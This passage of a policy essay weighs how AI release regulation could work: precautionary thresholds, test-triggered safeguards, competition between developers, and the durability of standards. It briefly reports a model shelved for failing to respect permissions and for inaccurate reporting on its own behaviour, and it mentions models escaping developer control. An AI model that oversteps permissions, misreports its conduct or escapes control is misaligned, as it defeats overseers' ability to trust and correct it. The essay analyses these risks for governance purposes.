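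The extra weight given to a wrong release over a needless delay also needs a limit. Kaur's threshold depends on how many times worse a wrong release is judged to be, and some models can still pass at a ratio of 100 or 1,000. Comparisons with human extinction can tempt people to make the ratio infinite, and then no model would pass, however small its risk. Sunstein has also defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms, provided that regulators consider the drawbacks of the precautions too.

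Thalidomide illustrates the benefits of withholding approval. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected an application to sell the drug before researchers found that it caused birth defects. Most of the harm occurred abroad, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of abnormal births in the United States at 17. Kelsey did not need proof that the drug was dangerous, and doctors knew how to collect better evidence of a drug's safety. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a positive control or stronger elicitation, but for the most capable models it could not yet tell the developer what evidence would settle whether the model is safe.

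### Careful and careless developers

Another reader of the 2023 post worried that strict rules might stop a responsible company from being the first to release very advanced AI, and let less responsible ones do so instead. This worry is most serious when a rule covers only some developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out four months after Claude Mythos 5 and is about as good at hacking. If an American law had delayed Mythos 5 by more than four months, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have reached the public first.

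The argument assumes that a careful company's lead makes the world safer. The company might use the lead to develop better safeguards and help defenders prepare. It might also show its rivals what is possible and give them a reason to hurry. Delaying the careful company does the most harm if its rivals keep going and learn nothing from its releases.

A shared limit would reduce this problem. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as part of a proposal for the industry to slow down together. If every serious competitor had to meet the same standard, and outsiders could verify that they did, a careful company would lose little by meeting it. The competition argument therefore supports extending a rule to all serious developers more than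 it supports having no rule, but it remains strong as long as other countries refuse to join.

The White House has rejected a formal approval process for AI. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July that the administration would not require licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But the government had restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, so American developers were still subject to government control without a licensing requirement.

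### Using tests to trigger safeguards

Some of these problems might disappear if nobody used tests to grant permission. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, so a developer could rely on tests only when they find a dangerous capability. The developer would add safeguards or stop the release if the hacking model completed a task, but could not cite its failure to complete any as proof of safety.

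Developers sometimes act on bad results without a regulator's order. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised concerns about whether it obeyed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better at sustained work on hard tasks but still fell short in respecting permissions and reporting on its own behaviour.

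But the developer also has to decide what to do when the tests find nothing. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a dangerous ability and the tests detect it in eight. If only a positive result triggers safeguards, the other two dangerous models are released without them. A rule could instead require safeguards on every model from the start, which would cover all ten dangerous models but also restrict the 90 harmless ones. If a clean test were enough to remove the safeguards, the same two dangerous models would lose them, so starting with safeguards helps only if removing them takes more evidence than a clean test.

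In a related criticism, Barnett and Thiergart warn against relying on evaluations to raise an alarm before a catastrophe, and argue that evaluations should not be the only trigger for precautions. A developer that follows this advice has to set a minimum level of protection without waiting for test results. It then has to justify that minimum, which reopens the argument about how much evidence is enough.

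OpenAI and Anthropic published competing policy proposals eight days apart in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block deployment. The institute notes that most of what this proposal would need to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Anthropic proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. As the institute describes them, neither proposal makes missing evidence a sufficient reason to stop a release.

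### Whether a strict standard would last

If no developer of a highly capable model can meet a standard, companies and governments will be under pressure to change it. Barnett and Thiergart expect this pressure even after an evaluation finds a danger, because companies would have strong economic and political incentives to find quick, incomplete fixes. Companies might also argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify halting development, though Barnett and Thiergart see its immaturity as a reason for more caution.

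Anthropic's proposals became more permissive within a few months. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The draft bill that leaked in October kept a power to block, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model could fail a safety test without meeting those conditions for blocking it.

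Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. The restrictions on Fable 5 gave the company some reason for that fear. Anthropic has suggested that future policy proposals will address some of the criticisms, so the October draft may not be its final position.

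A standard can also weaken without a change in wording if the people who apply it become less demanding. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted repeat work would still have a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their judgment of a model's safety.

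Insurance would work better for moderate harms than for the worst ones. An insurer with $10 billion of capital would lose all of it in a $10 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $1 trillion one, so it would have little reason to charge extra for the larger risk. Anthropic (2026) argued in its June framework that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. Such liability would keep some pressure on developers whose tests had missed a danger, but it has the same limit, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

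Some strict standards have lasted and become stricter. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. After thalidomide, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to run trials of effectiveness as well as safety. *Certified Safe* also points to American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. In both industries, companies could meet the standard and still sell their products.

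Aircraft software is a closer comparison for AI, because regulators kept a target that testing could not verify and accepted evidence about the development process in place of test results. AI regulators who set a limit of 1 in 100,000 might do the same, which would weaken the standard unless the developer's procedures were known to reduce the risk.

The process proposed in *Certified Safe* would make any weakening easier to see. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model above the computation threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would run the experiments only after training finished, and the regulator would check the results against the list. *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among its hardest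 unsolved problems. The regulator might still ask for too little, but it would have set its requirements before it knew whether the model had completed any of the 520 tasks.
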